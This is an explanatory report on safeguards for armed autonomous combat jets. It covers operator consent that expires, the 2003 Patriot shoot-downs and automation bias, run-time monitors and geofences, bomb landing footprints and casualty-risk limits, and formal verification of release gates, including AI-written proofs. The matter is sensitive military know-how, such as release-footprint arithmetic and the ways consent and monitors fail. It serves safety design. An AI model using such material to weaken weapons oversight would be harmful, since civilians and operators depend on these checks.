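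The simplest remedy is for approvals to expire, and the guide suggests considering a "time of validity" for all safety-significant commands. This jet flies five kilometres in 20 seconds, so an approval meant to hold only within that distance should expire after 20 seconds. The clock should start when the sensors recorded the picture that the pilot saw. If that picture was four seconds old and the pilot took eight seconds to decide, only eight seconds remain. An approval this short would have prevented the accident over the town, but it would also rule out every long chase.

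Requiring the jet to get a new confirmation from the pilot before it fires would also prevent the accident, because no confirmation can arrive while the link is down. But if one pilot supervises four jets and each needs a new confirmation every 20 seconds, the pilot receives a request every five seconds on average and may soon approve them without looking. Requesting confirmation only once, just before release, reduces the number of requests but leaves the pilot very little time to answer.

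Builders can also cancel consent when the link fails, by keeping the relay closed only while a regular signal arrives from the operator. Under the guide, the system should enter a safe state if it unexpectedly loses communications for a set time. Consent should also lapse when one operator hands the jet to another, because the second operator never judged the shot. Depending on the link is a considerable disadvantage in combat, because an enemy can disarm the jet by blocking the link, and the jet can't shoot while it keeps radio silence to stay hidden. An air force could make an exception for self-defence, but then the aircraft would again be acting on a stored approval.

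In July, the Air Force also promised that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". No radio link works at all times, so this can be strictly true only of a jet that never loses contact. A more realistic promise would be that a CCA cannot fire while out of contact, but the Air Force did not promise this in July.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Some of the best evidence on how well people supervise automated weapons comes from Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, the manufacturer, described Patriot as having "automated operations" with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003,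 Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The jet's identification transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second identification method, and its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

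The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew consented to the shot, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it.

In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who investigated both shoot-downs, describes how the second followed from an attempt to prevent a repeat of the first. After the first, units switched their launchers to standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode,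 so the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

The system treated a change of readiness as consent, although the officer had not meant to consent. The same could happen on an autonomous jet if an approval was already stored and the operator then switched on master arm, changed mode or restored a lost link. Designers can prevent this by requiring a separate fire command that no other action can trigger.

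Official reviews mostly called for more human control. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but the campaign involved only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare error was likely to hit one eventually. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace.

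Hawley doubts that putting a person in charge is enough. People are poor at watching a machine that almost always works and then taking over within a minute, and a crew without enough training makes the weapon "a de facto fully automated system". Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on procurement, arguing that the contractors who wrote Patriot's software were too disconnected from the soldiers who used it. The F/A-18 case supports both views. A better-trained officer might have remembered which mode the batteries were in, but with a better design, forgetting the mode would not have led to a missile launch.

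Tighter control also weakened the defence against ballistic missiles. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to get permission first, so the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", as Hawley puts it. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

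### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from partly hidden pictures. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

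Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with some background, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by about 1.7.

These figures measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. Many therefore had good reason to take advice, which makes them poor substitutes for trained operators.

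Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested people closer to the job. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

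The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the study cannot prove it. They also scored higher in practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent, although the analysis adjusted for practice scores. Even the cadets followed about one in 12 wrong suggestions in rounds where they could have checked the answer against a guide.

By the researchers' count, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but caution that some people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves rather than because they distrusted the system. The figure is probably far too high, since the advice was right in only about half the trials and people would have had to reject nearly all of the correct advice to reach it. The count seems to include participants whose first answer was already right and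 who kept it.

More reliable software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a thousand correct tracks has little reason to examine the next one closely. Training does not fully solve this. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, display design contributes to automation bias even among pilots.

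### Whether the person is the essential safeguard

Supporters of human control argue that a person may know things the system does not, such as that a friendly patrol is due back or that a road is full of refugees. A person can also refuse a shot in a situation no rule covers, and can be held accountable for the decision afterwards. US policy also calls for human judgment over the use of force. The Patriot cases partly support this view, since more doubt from the operators would probably have saved the Tornado.

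Sceptics reply that people were in charge in the same cases. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that automation bias erodes an operator's ability to use a system responsibly. Hawley writes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, says the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and therefore calls for certification before the government awards a contract.

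People can also overrule a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Ding instead treats choices about software development as central to the case, so the incident is not clear evidence that the machine alone would have done better.

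Automatic checks could have prevented both Patriot accidents. A rule requiring the track to keep its classification for longer would probably have saved the Tornado, and a separate firing command would have saved the F/A-18. Unlike human operators, such checks aren't affected by boredom or time pressure. But they apply only to situations that someone foresaw, and the extra delay would have let a real anti-radiation missile get closer to the battery.

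The evidence favours using both human consent and automatic checks, with the checks able to block a shot but never to approve one. Suppose an automatic check stops nine out of ten bad shots, and a hurried operator stops only one in ten of those that remain. Together they let through 9 per cent of bad shots, compared with 10 per cent for the check alone. The operator adds little but does no harm, unless the builders drop the check because a person is supposedly in control, in which case 90 per cent of bad shots get through.

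An air force can test how much its operators' consent adds to safety. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed them on. Exercises for CCA operators could include friendly aircraft labelled as hostile and outdated approvals, and the air force could count how many of these shots the operators refuse. For a fair test, the exercises would have to run for hours, with several jets per operator and almost all the other tracks labelled correctly.

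## Blocking release over populated areas

An automatic check can block a release that an operator has approved, and location is one of the most useful things to check. A location limit prevents release wherever the weapon could land among people, even if the mission software commands it. To build one, engineers need a program simple enough to trust, a good estimate of where the weapon could land, and a decision about how much risk to allow.

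### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a small, separately checked program that supervises complex software, which may include learned components. The monitor compares each command from that software with a few safety rules and either passes it on or blocks it. If it blocks the command, a simple fallback takes over, such as a level turn away from a boundary.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic version, the Simplex architecture. It has a monitor, a backup controller and logic that switches between the backup and the main software. Its main advantage is that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time they change the main software. This could save a lot of verification work on a jet like the X-62A, whose developers kept changing its flight-critical code between flights. Hobbs and colleagues caution that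 engineers still need some confidence in the main software. If the software sends one dangerous command on every flight, a monitor that misses one in 1,000 will let one through about every 1,000 flights.

ASTM International turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The US Department of Defense's 2021 guide cites F3269 as one way to build a "deterministic checkpoint", where predictable software or a person can review what an unpredictable program is about to do. F3269 allows several fallbacks side by side, such as one for terrain and one for no-fly zones, and these can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a jet that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a boundary that software enforces. If the logic responds to the ground first, the jet may cross the boundary while climbing.

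*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a simple test in which a script sent a real, unarmed drone a target 30 metres outside its geofence. The server rejected the target, and the drone held its position and then landed normally.

Engineers can also build the limit into the learned component. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) does this for a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, which left its desired path to avoid geofences. This removes the need for a separate filter, but one computer fault could then make both the limit and the program it restricts fail. A separate monitor is therefore safer for weapons release.

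### Two monitors on F-16s

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service since 2014. It continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. When that path comes within a small buffer of the terrain on a stored map, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

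The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, which may be a later count. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths caused by pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The saves are strong evidence that a simple monitor with a stored map can work in service, but they don't show how often it failed to act when it should have.

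The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. If a subsystem that Auto GCAS relies on fails, it stays passive and leaves the pilot to fly. A release monitor should instead respond to a failure by holding the firing circuit open, because a passive monitor would let every release command through.

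Operators are as tempted to bypass a monitor that raises false alarms as a lock that blocks valid shots. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

A newer monitor limits where the jet flies. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes the pilot's command with a backup command, in this case for a level 180-degree turn:

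command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is almost 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. Over five flights, pilots tried to break through geofences and altitude limits, and the monitor stopped them in all 14 test scenarios. The jet did exceed its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's model assumed. The model also ignores wind and treats the jet as a single point, so the mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft.

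A monitor of this kind has to act early. A jet flying at 200 metres a second in a 60-degree bank has a turn radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so if it is heading straight for a boundary, it must start turning at least that far away. Weapon release, by contrast, has no intermediate command, and an unguided bomb cannot be recalled, so the monitor must finish its check before the firing signal goes out.

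A blocked release command can become outdated, just as an approval can. Designers should therefore require a new command after every refusal, so that the old one does not release the weapon as soon as the monitor allows release again.

### Where the weapon could land

A bomb keeps the aircraft's forward speed when it leaves the rack. Suppose a jet flies level at 200 metres a second, 3,000 metres above flat ground, and drops an unguided bomb. Ignoring drag:

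time to fall = √(2 × height ÷ gravity) = √(2 × 3,000 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 25 seconds

distance travelled = 200 × 25 = 5,000 metres

A bomb travels forward as it falls, so a jet over open fields can hit a town five kilometres ahead, while a jet over the far edge of a town can drop a bomb that lands well clear of it. A limit based on the aircraft's position would allow the first release and block the second. The monitor should instead calculate the hazard footprint, the ground area where the weapon or its debris could land if released now, and compare it with a map of where people are.

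The footprint needs a margin for errors. The sizes below are assumptions, chosen to show how much each error matters.

| Error | Assumed size | Shift in the landing point |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position | 30 metres | 30 metres |
| Delay between check and release | 0.5 seconds | 100 metres |
| Aircraft speed | 2 metres a second | 50 metres |
| Unmeasured climb | 1 degree | 70 metres |
| Unmeasured wind | 15 metres a second | Up to 370 metres |
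| All in the same direction | | About 620 metres |

The monitor would have to block release if anyone might be within about 620 metres of the predicted impact point, plus the reach of the blast and fragments. It would also have to account for drag, which makes the bomb land short of the five-kilometre point. A monitor that ignored drag could allow a release that endangers a village just before that point.

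A check like this would probably have prevented the Pocheon accident, in which two jets dropped bombs outside their training range. A monitor that stored the range's boundaries would have blocked the release whatever target the pilots had loaded. The boundaries would have to come from a source other than the mission cartridge, or the same preparation error could corrupt them too.

Guided missiles have much larger footprints because they can steer. Feller, a safety engineer at the Israeli weapons developer Rafael, uses the term "kinematic footprint" for all the points that a weapon or its debris may reach, usually a far larger area than the expected impact zone. A missile that could fly 50 kilometres in any direction would have a footprint of about 7,900 square kilometres, some 6,500 times the area of the bomb's 620-metre circle. A working missile may land within metres of its target, but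 one with a steering fault could land almost anywhere in that footprint.

Feller points out that absolute safety would require a test range to evacuate the whole footprint. Over most countries, a monitor that allowed release only when the footprint was empty would block nearly every missile shot. A self-destruct device can shrink the footprint by ending the flight when the missile strays, although the debris still falls. In an air-to-air shot, the monitor must account for the target's wreckage as well. Designers also have to estimate how likely the missile is to land in each part of the footprint.

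### Expected casualties

The basic calculation multiplies three quantities:

expected deaths = chance of accidental release × lethal area × population density

The lethal area is the area within which the weapon would kill a person. Suppose it is 10,000 square metres, or 0.01 square kilometres, and the weapon lands in a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre. It would kill about 30 people. If the chance of an accidental release over the town is one in a million per flight, the result is:

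0.000001 × 0.01 × 3,000 = 0.00003 expected deaths per flight

That averages one death per 33,000 flights, though in practice about 30 people would die together on one flight in a million.

US test ranges use similar calculations. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), known as RCC 321, recommends these limits for the public on each mission:

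| What the range counts | Risk to any one person | Expected number among the whole public |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries and deaths | 1 in a million | 0.0001 |
| Deaths only | 1 in 10 million | 0.00003 |

Keese and Barton report in *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis* that Sandia National Laboratories had long used the one-in-a-million figure for people who were not taking part in its hazardous tests.

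The example is exactly at the limit for expected deaths, but the risk to any one resident is far lower. If the weapon were equally likely to land anywhere in a town of 20 square kilometres, each resident's chance of dying would be one in two billion per flight. A rule that limited only individual risk would therefore allow much more risk to the town as a whole.

The result depends heavily on the rack and the fuze. The 1998 specification for American bomb racks allowed one inadvertent arming and release in 10,000 missions. If every such release happened over this town and the bomb exploded, the expected deaths would be 100 times the limit. If the fuze stayed safe and the falling bomb could kill only people within about 10 square metres, the expected deaths would be a tenth of the limit.

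The Range Commanders Council warns that the 90 per cent confidence bounds for the risk of a rocket launch can span several orders of magnitude. A range should therefore calculate the uncertainty whenever its risk estimate exceeds a third of the main limit. The council also wants ranges to keep hazards away from people altogether, and to rely on probabilities only where they can't.

A limit per mission is also much weaker for a large fleet than for an occasional test. If 500 jets each flew over the town once a day at exactly the per-mission limit, they would kill five or six people a year on average. For ranges that manage the risk of death annually, RCC 321 sets a limit of 0.001 expected deaths per year, which the fleet would use up in 34 flights.

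RCC 321 excludes aviation and drone operations, so it is a useful comparison for armed jets but not a rule for them. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) covers experimental drones and calls for less than one expected casualty per million flight hours. That limit applies to casualties from crashes, not from weapons that leave the aircraft. An air force that wanted a limit for armed patrols would have to set its own.

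### Lost or false position

The monitor can't place the footprint correctly if it has the wrong position for the aircraft. In December 2020, an F-16 lost satellite data shortly after takeoff on a night training flight in Michigan, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*. The pilot tried to realign the navigation system in flight and died when the jet crashed. Three years later, another F-16 crashed in bad weather near Kunsan, South Korea, after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* reports that this failure disabled the main flight and navigation instruments. If a release monitor and the mission software relied on the same unit, both would lose their position when it failed.

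When satellite signals disappear, an aircraft can still estimate its position from its own motion, but the error grows over time. If the error grows by 1.5 kilometres an hour, the monitor should add 500 metres to the footprint's margin after 20 minutes and keep widening it. The aircraft could still fire over open sea but would soon be unable to fire near towns. If the monitor has no reliable position, it should block every release.

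A false position is more dangerous because the data look normal. The monitor should compare the satellite position with the inertial estimate and with the measured height of the ground below, and block release if they disagree. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking for stale signals and unreasonable values. An error that grows slowly may still pass all these checks, which is a reason to keep a generous margin even when the measurements agree.

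Blocking release when satellite signals are unreliable has a serious drawback. Commanders would object that the signals are least reliable in war, so an enemy could disarm the jets by disrupting the signals. But a monitor that ignored the disruption would allow release over a town if it misjudged the jet's position.

### Outdated population maps

Population maps usually show where people live, not where they are at a given moment. A field that is empty on the map may hold a refugee camp or a weekly market. Test ranges have an easier task because they can fence off land and watch it. The 2018 drone criteria call for both measures when a range claims that an area is unpopulated.

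A monitor should never treat land as empty just because the map shows nobody there. It could assume a minimum population density everywhere, and a higher one where the map is old or people are known to be fleeing. New sensor data should be able to add a restriction automatically, but only an authorised person should be able to remove one. Detecting people in a field with a camera is good evidence that the field is occupied, but a camera may miss people under trees or roofs.

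Military planners would object that this blocks attacks on places whose residents left months ago. Humanitarian groups might worry that crews would take the monitor's permission as proof that nobody was there. The planners' problem is easier to solve because someone with recent evidence can update the map before the mission.

### Fighting inside a city

A strict ban on release over populated areas would make the jets useless to troops fighting in a city and stop the jets from shooting down a cruise missile above it.

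The test-range limits don't help here because they apply to accidents. When a commander orders an attack, the chance of release is close to one, so the bomb in the earlier example would be expected to kill 30 people, a million times the range's limit. A small program cannot make the legal and moral judgment of whether an attack justifies such harm.

The monitor can enforce limits that a commander sets. A commander could open a small area to one type of weapon for a few minutes, and the monitor would block any release unless the predicted landing point and the full margin around it were inside that area. This would stop a bomb with mistyped coordinates from hitting another district. It would also rule out most unguided bombs, because a margin of 620 metres in every direction doesn't fit inside a few city blocks.

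Blocking release over populated areas would not stop a guided bomb that fails after release. Each launch would add 0.06 expected deaths, assuming the same bomb and population density, roughly the Russian rate of two stray bombs per 1,000 launches, and strays that explode among residents. The commander should know that figure before allowing release in the area.

Troops under fire would object to any delay. Critics of autonomous weapons would object that the limit on release over populated areas is easiest to lift where it protects the most people. They are right, but if nobody could lift the limit, the air force would probably abandon it at the first urgent request for help, and might then remove the monitor altogether.

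### An aircraft in trouble

A failing jet may have to jettison its weapons or crash with them aboard. Suppose it carries one bomb over the town in the earlier example. If it jettisons the bomb with the fuze safe, the bomb can kill people within about 10 square metres, which gives 0.03 expected deaths. If the jet crashes in an equally crowded place and the fire sets off the bomb, the explosion kills about 30 people. Jettisoning over the town is therefore better if the bomb has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding in the crash. This comparison leaves out deaths from the crash itself and assumes the fuze stays safe.

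Delaying jettison is often the best option. At 200 metres a second, the bomb's landing point moves a kilometre every five seconds, so a jet that can fly for another half-minute may be able to drop the bomb on farmland. The monitor should block jettison until the landing point reaches the emptiest ground within range. It should allow jettison over houses only when the jet is about to crash among people anyway.

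Planning can make this choice easier. Under the US Department of Defense's guide, operators should be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, and damaged drones follow alternate routes under the 2018 range criteria. Planners could also mark jettison areas along each route.

The air force might object that it could lose an expensive jet by waiting, though this argument is weaker than it would be for a crewed fighter because nobody is aboard. Residents could reasonably object to any rule that permits dropping even unarmed bombs on their homes. Safety engineers would worry that a faulty engine sensor could trigger a false emergency and bypass the location limit. The monitor should therefore require two independent signs of trouble, such as a loss of engine power and a loss of height.

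### Faults downstream of the monitor

A location limit can block only the commands that pass through it. If the monitor controls a relay in the firing circuit, stray current between the relay and the rack can still release a bomb, as can a blow that jolts the hooks open.

Suppose the mission software wrongly commands a release over a town once in 10,000 flights, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these commands. Bad commands then cause one release in 10 million flights. If electrical faults beyond the relay cause another release in every million flights, the total is 1.1 releases per million flights, and even a perfect monitor would reduce it only to one. Proving the monitor's code correct would not reduce the risk from these electrical faults.

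Designers can shorten the unprotected wiring by putting the relay next to the rack. They can also have the monitor keep the rack's mechanical interlock locked whenever the footprint covers people, to keep a stray pulse from opening it. The remaining faults still require independent circuits and a safe fuze.

Limiting where the aircraft flies also helps against these faults. A bomb that falls off a jet lands roughly where a bomb dropped on purpose would, so planners can choose a route that keeps the landing point away from towns throughout the flight. A geofence monitor like the one on the X-62A could enforce such a route if engineers changed it to track the landing point instead of the jet. The detours would take extra fuel and time, and they would not help at a base surrounded by houses, where every takeoff with live weapons passes over homes.

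## Proving that software will not release a weapon

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system, or its code, satisfies a stated property. Engineers can use it to prove that a release monitor obeys its rule in every case, whereas testing might cover only thousands of cases.

The model describes exactly which values the system stores, which inputs can reach it, and how each step changes the stored values. The property is a statement about the model that is either true or false, such as "the release circuit is never closed while master arm is off". The proof shows that the property holds in every situation the model allows, including those nobody thought to test, but it does not cover situations the model leaves out.

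For a small system, a program called a model checker can examine every state. Ten yes-or-no values give 1,024 states, but thirty give more than a billion. For larger programs, engineers write a chain of logical deductions, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step.

### A release gate with three conditions

Suppose a small program, the gate, sits between the mission software and a relay in the firing circuit. The gate's clock ticks ten times a second. In each tick it reads three inputs:

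- A: master arm is on.
- C: a consent signal from the operator is arriving.
- Z: the place where the weapon would land is in a permitted zone.

R means that the gate is open, which lets the firing signal through. In words, the rule is that the gate may open only if the aircraft is armed, the operator consents and the zone is permitted, all now. In logic, where → means "implies" and ∧ means "and", it is:

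always (R → (A ∧ C ∧ Z))

The three inputs give eight states, and the rule allows release in one of them.

| Armed | Consent | Permitted zone | May the gate open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A gate that rereads all three inputs in each tick and opens only in the last state obeys the rule. A gate that never opens also obeys it, because the rule only restricts opening. Engineers therefore add a second property, which requires the gate to open if the mission software requests a release and all three conditions hold.

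Storing consent breaks the rule. Radio links lose messages, so a designer may store the consent to keep a shot from failing when one signal goes missing. In this design, the first signal sets a value M to "yes", M stays "yes" until the weapon leaves, and the gate checks M instead of C. The model now has four yes-or-no values and 16 combinations, but only 12 can occur because an arriving signal always sets M. The gate is open in two of the 12, and in one of those two no consent signal is arriving.

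A model checker finds that state and prints the steps that lead to it. Throughout the table, the aircraft is armed and the mission software is requesting a release.

| Tick | Consent signal | Permitted zone | Gate with stored consent | Ticks since consent | Gate with an age limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrives | No | Shut | 0 | Shut |
| 2 | None | No | Shut | 1 | Shut |
| 3 | None | No | Shut | 2 | Shut |
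| 4 | None | Yes | Open | 3 | Shut |

Testers could easily miss this fault, because the gate behaves correctly whenever the operator consents inside the permitted zone.

The last two columns show a repair in which the designer replaces M with a counter, k, of the ticks since the last consent signal. Each new signal sets k to 0. Otherwise k rises by one each tick until it reaches 3, which means the consent is stale. The gate opens only if A and Z hold and k is at most 2.

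The repair changes the rule as well as the gate. The new gate can open one or two ticks after a signal, when no consent is arriving, so it fails the original rule. It meets a revised one:

always (R → (A ∧ Z ∧ a consent signal arrived at most two ticks ago))

A person must decide whether a fifth of a second is close enough to "now". A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 50 metres in that time, and whether that is acceptable can't be settled by proof.

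The proof of the revised rule uses induction, which shows that something is true at the start and that each step keeps it true:

1. At the start, k is 3. No signal has arrived, so "stale" is correct.
2. Suppose k is correct in one tick. If a signal arrives in the next, k becomes 0, which is correct. If none arrives, k rises by one or stays at 3, which is also correct.
3. So k is correct in every tick, however long the flight lasts.
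4. The gate opens only when A and Z hold and k is at most 2. Since k is correct, a consent signal arrived at most two ticks ago.

The starting value of k is easy to get wrong because 0 is a common default. If k started at 0, then for two ticks after every restart the gate would accept consent that nobody had given. The proof would fail at step 1, showing the programmer where the mistake is.

The model still contains no targets, so the theorem would hold even if the gate opened for a shot at the wrong track. To rule that out, the designers would have to add track numbers to both the model and the rule.

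### The seL4 kernel and an uncrewed helicopter

The proof above concerns a description of a program, but an aircraft runs machine code, often on a processor that other programs share. The best-known attempt to extend proof to running machine code is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which memory and devices. A microkernel keeps that core as small as possible.

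*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes a proof that the seL4 kernel's 10,000 lines of C code behave only as an abstract specification of the kernel allows. For one family of processors, the proof extends to the compiled machine code, so the result does not depend on trusting the compiler. A further theorem, called integrity, states that a program running on the kernel can change data only if the system's access policy allows it.

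Integrity would be valuable for a release gate. If engineers put the gate and the mission software in separate compartments and let only a request pass between them, no bug in the mission software could reset the counter k. This provides part of the separation that a second computer would provide, but both programs would still share a processor and a power supply, so one hardware fault could affect both.

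The American research agency DARPA tested the approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme began with a small quadcopter, which Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* describes, and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 professional attackers hired by DARPA gained enough control of the original helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt its mission computer on seL4. They first moved the old software whole into a virtual machine, then split it into compartments, and finally rewrote the critical parts as small separate programs.

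In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew itself around hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard who did not touch the controls. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the team had given them full control of the camera's compartment. The attackers compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

The programme was about attacks, but the integrity theorem applies equally to accidents because it holds regardless of why a program misbehaves. The flight tested whether the engineers had overlooked an assumption or an interface. One flight is modest evidence that they had not, though an attacker with full access is a much harder test than a random fault.

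Much of the helicopter's software remained unproved. According to Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the researchers proved several properties of the whole system, including memory safety. But Klein and colleagues write that the link between their theorems and the overall security analysis was informal. The networking code was ordinary C, and the mission manager was written in a language that rules out certain crashes but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour.

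The camera's compartment could still send false data to the mission manager, which checked what it received. A release gate would have the same weakness, because a camera program could report an empty field where there is a market without leaving its compartment or violating any proved property.

### The falling cost of proof

Proofs on this scale used to take an enormous amount of work. seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). That is about 20 lines of proof for each line of code.

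In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reported using Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4.

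EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries, whereas the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes at the 239 entry points. The proofs apply to a model of the processor and operating system.

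This property is much weaker than the one proved for seL4. An image library that turned every picture upside down would satisfy it, and so would the gate with stored consent, because it never crashes. The project therefore shows that long proofs now take little effort, but it is weaker evidence about the effort needed to prove that a program does the right thing.

The AI that writes such a proof does not need to be trusted, because the proof checker, a small program that has itself been verified, rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). However, the checker does not establish whether the property was the right one to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company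 that sells help with those tasks, but the gate example supports their argument, since its proof takes four short steps and the hard part was deciding what "now" should mean.

For a program as small as a release gate, cost is no longer a good reason to skip a proof. People should still write the rule that the code is proved to follow, because if one AI system writes both the rule and the code, it can put the same misunderstanding in both, and the proof will still succeed.

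### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can also prove properties of learned components, but the difficulty grows quickly with their size. In a common type of neural network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore in one of two modes, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, a 91-digit number.

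In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tried to prove properties of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set by training. Each network takes five values describing the two aircraft and advises a turn. One property might be that the network never advises turning towards an aircraft that is close on the right. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

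Modern tools avoid most of the combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose a network subtracts one neuron's output from another's, and both outputs equal the input x, which lies between 0 and 1. The result is always 0. But a tool that tracks only the range of each neuron calculates bounds of −1 and 1 for the difference, which are too loose to prove that the result never exceeds 0.6. If the tool splits the range of x in half, each neuron's output varies by only 0.5 within each half. The bounds on the difference then narrow to −0.5 and 0.5 in both halves, which proves the property. Tools repeat such splits until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

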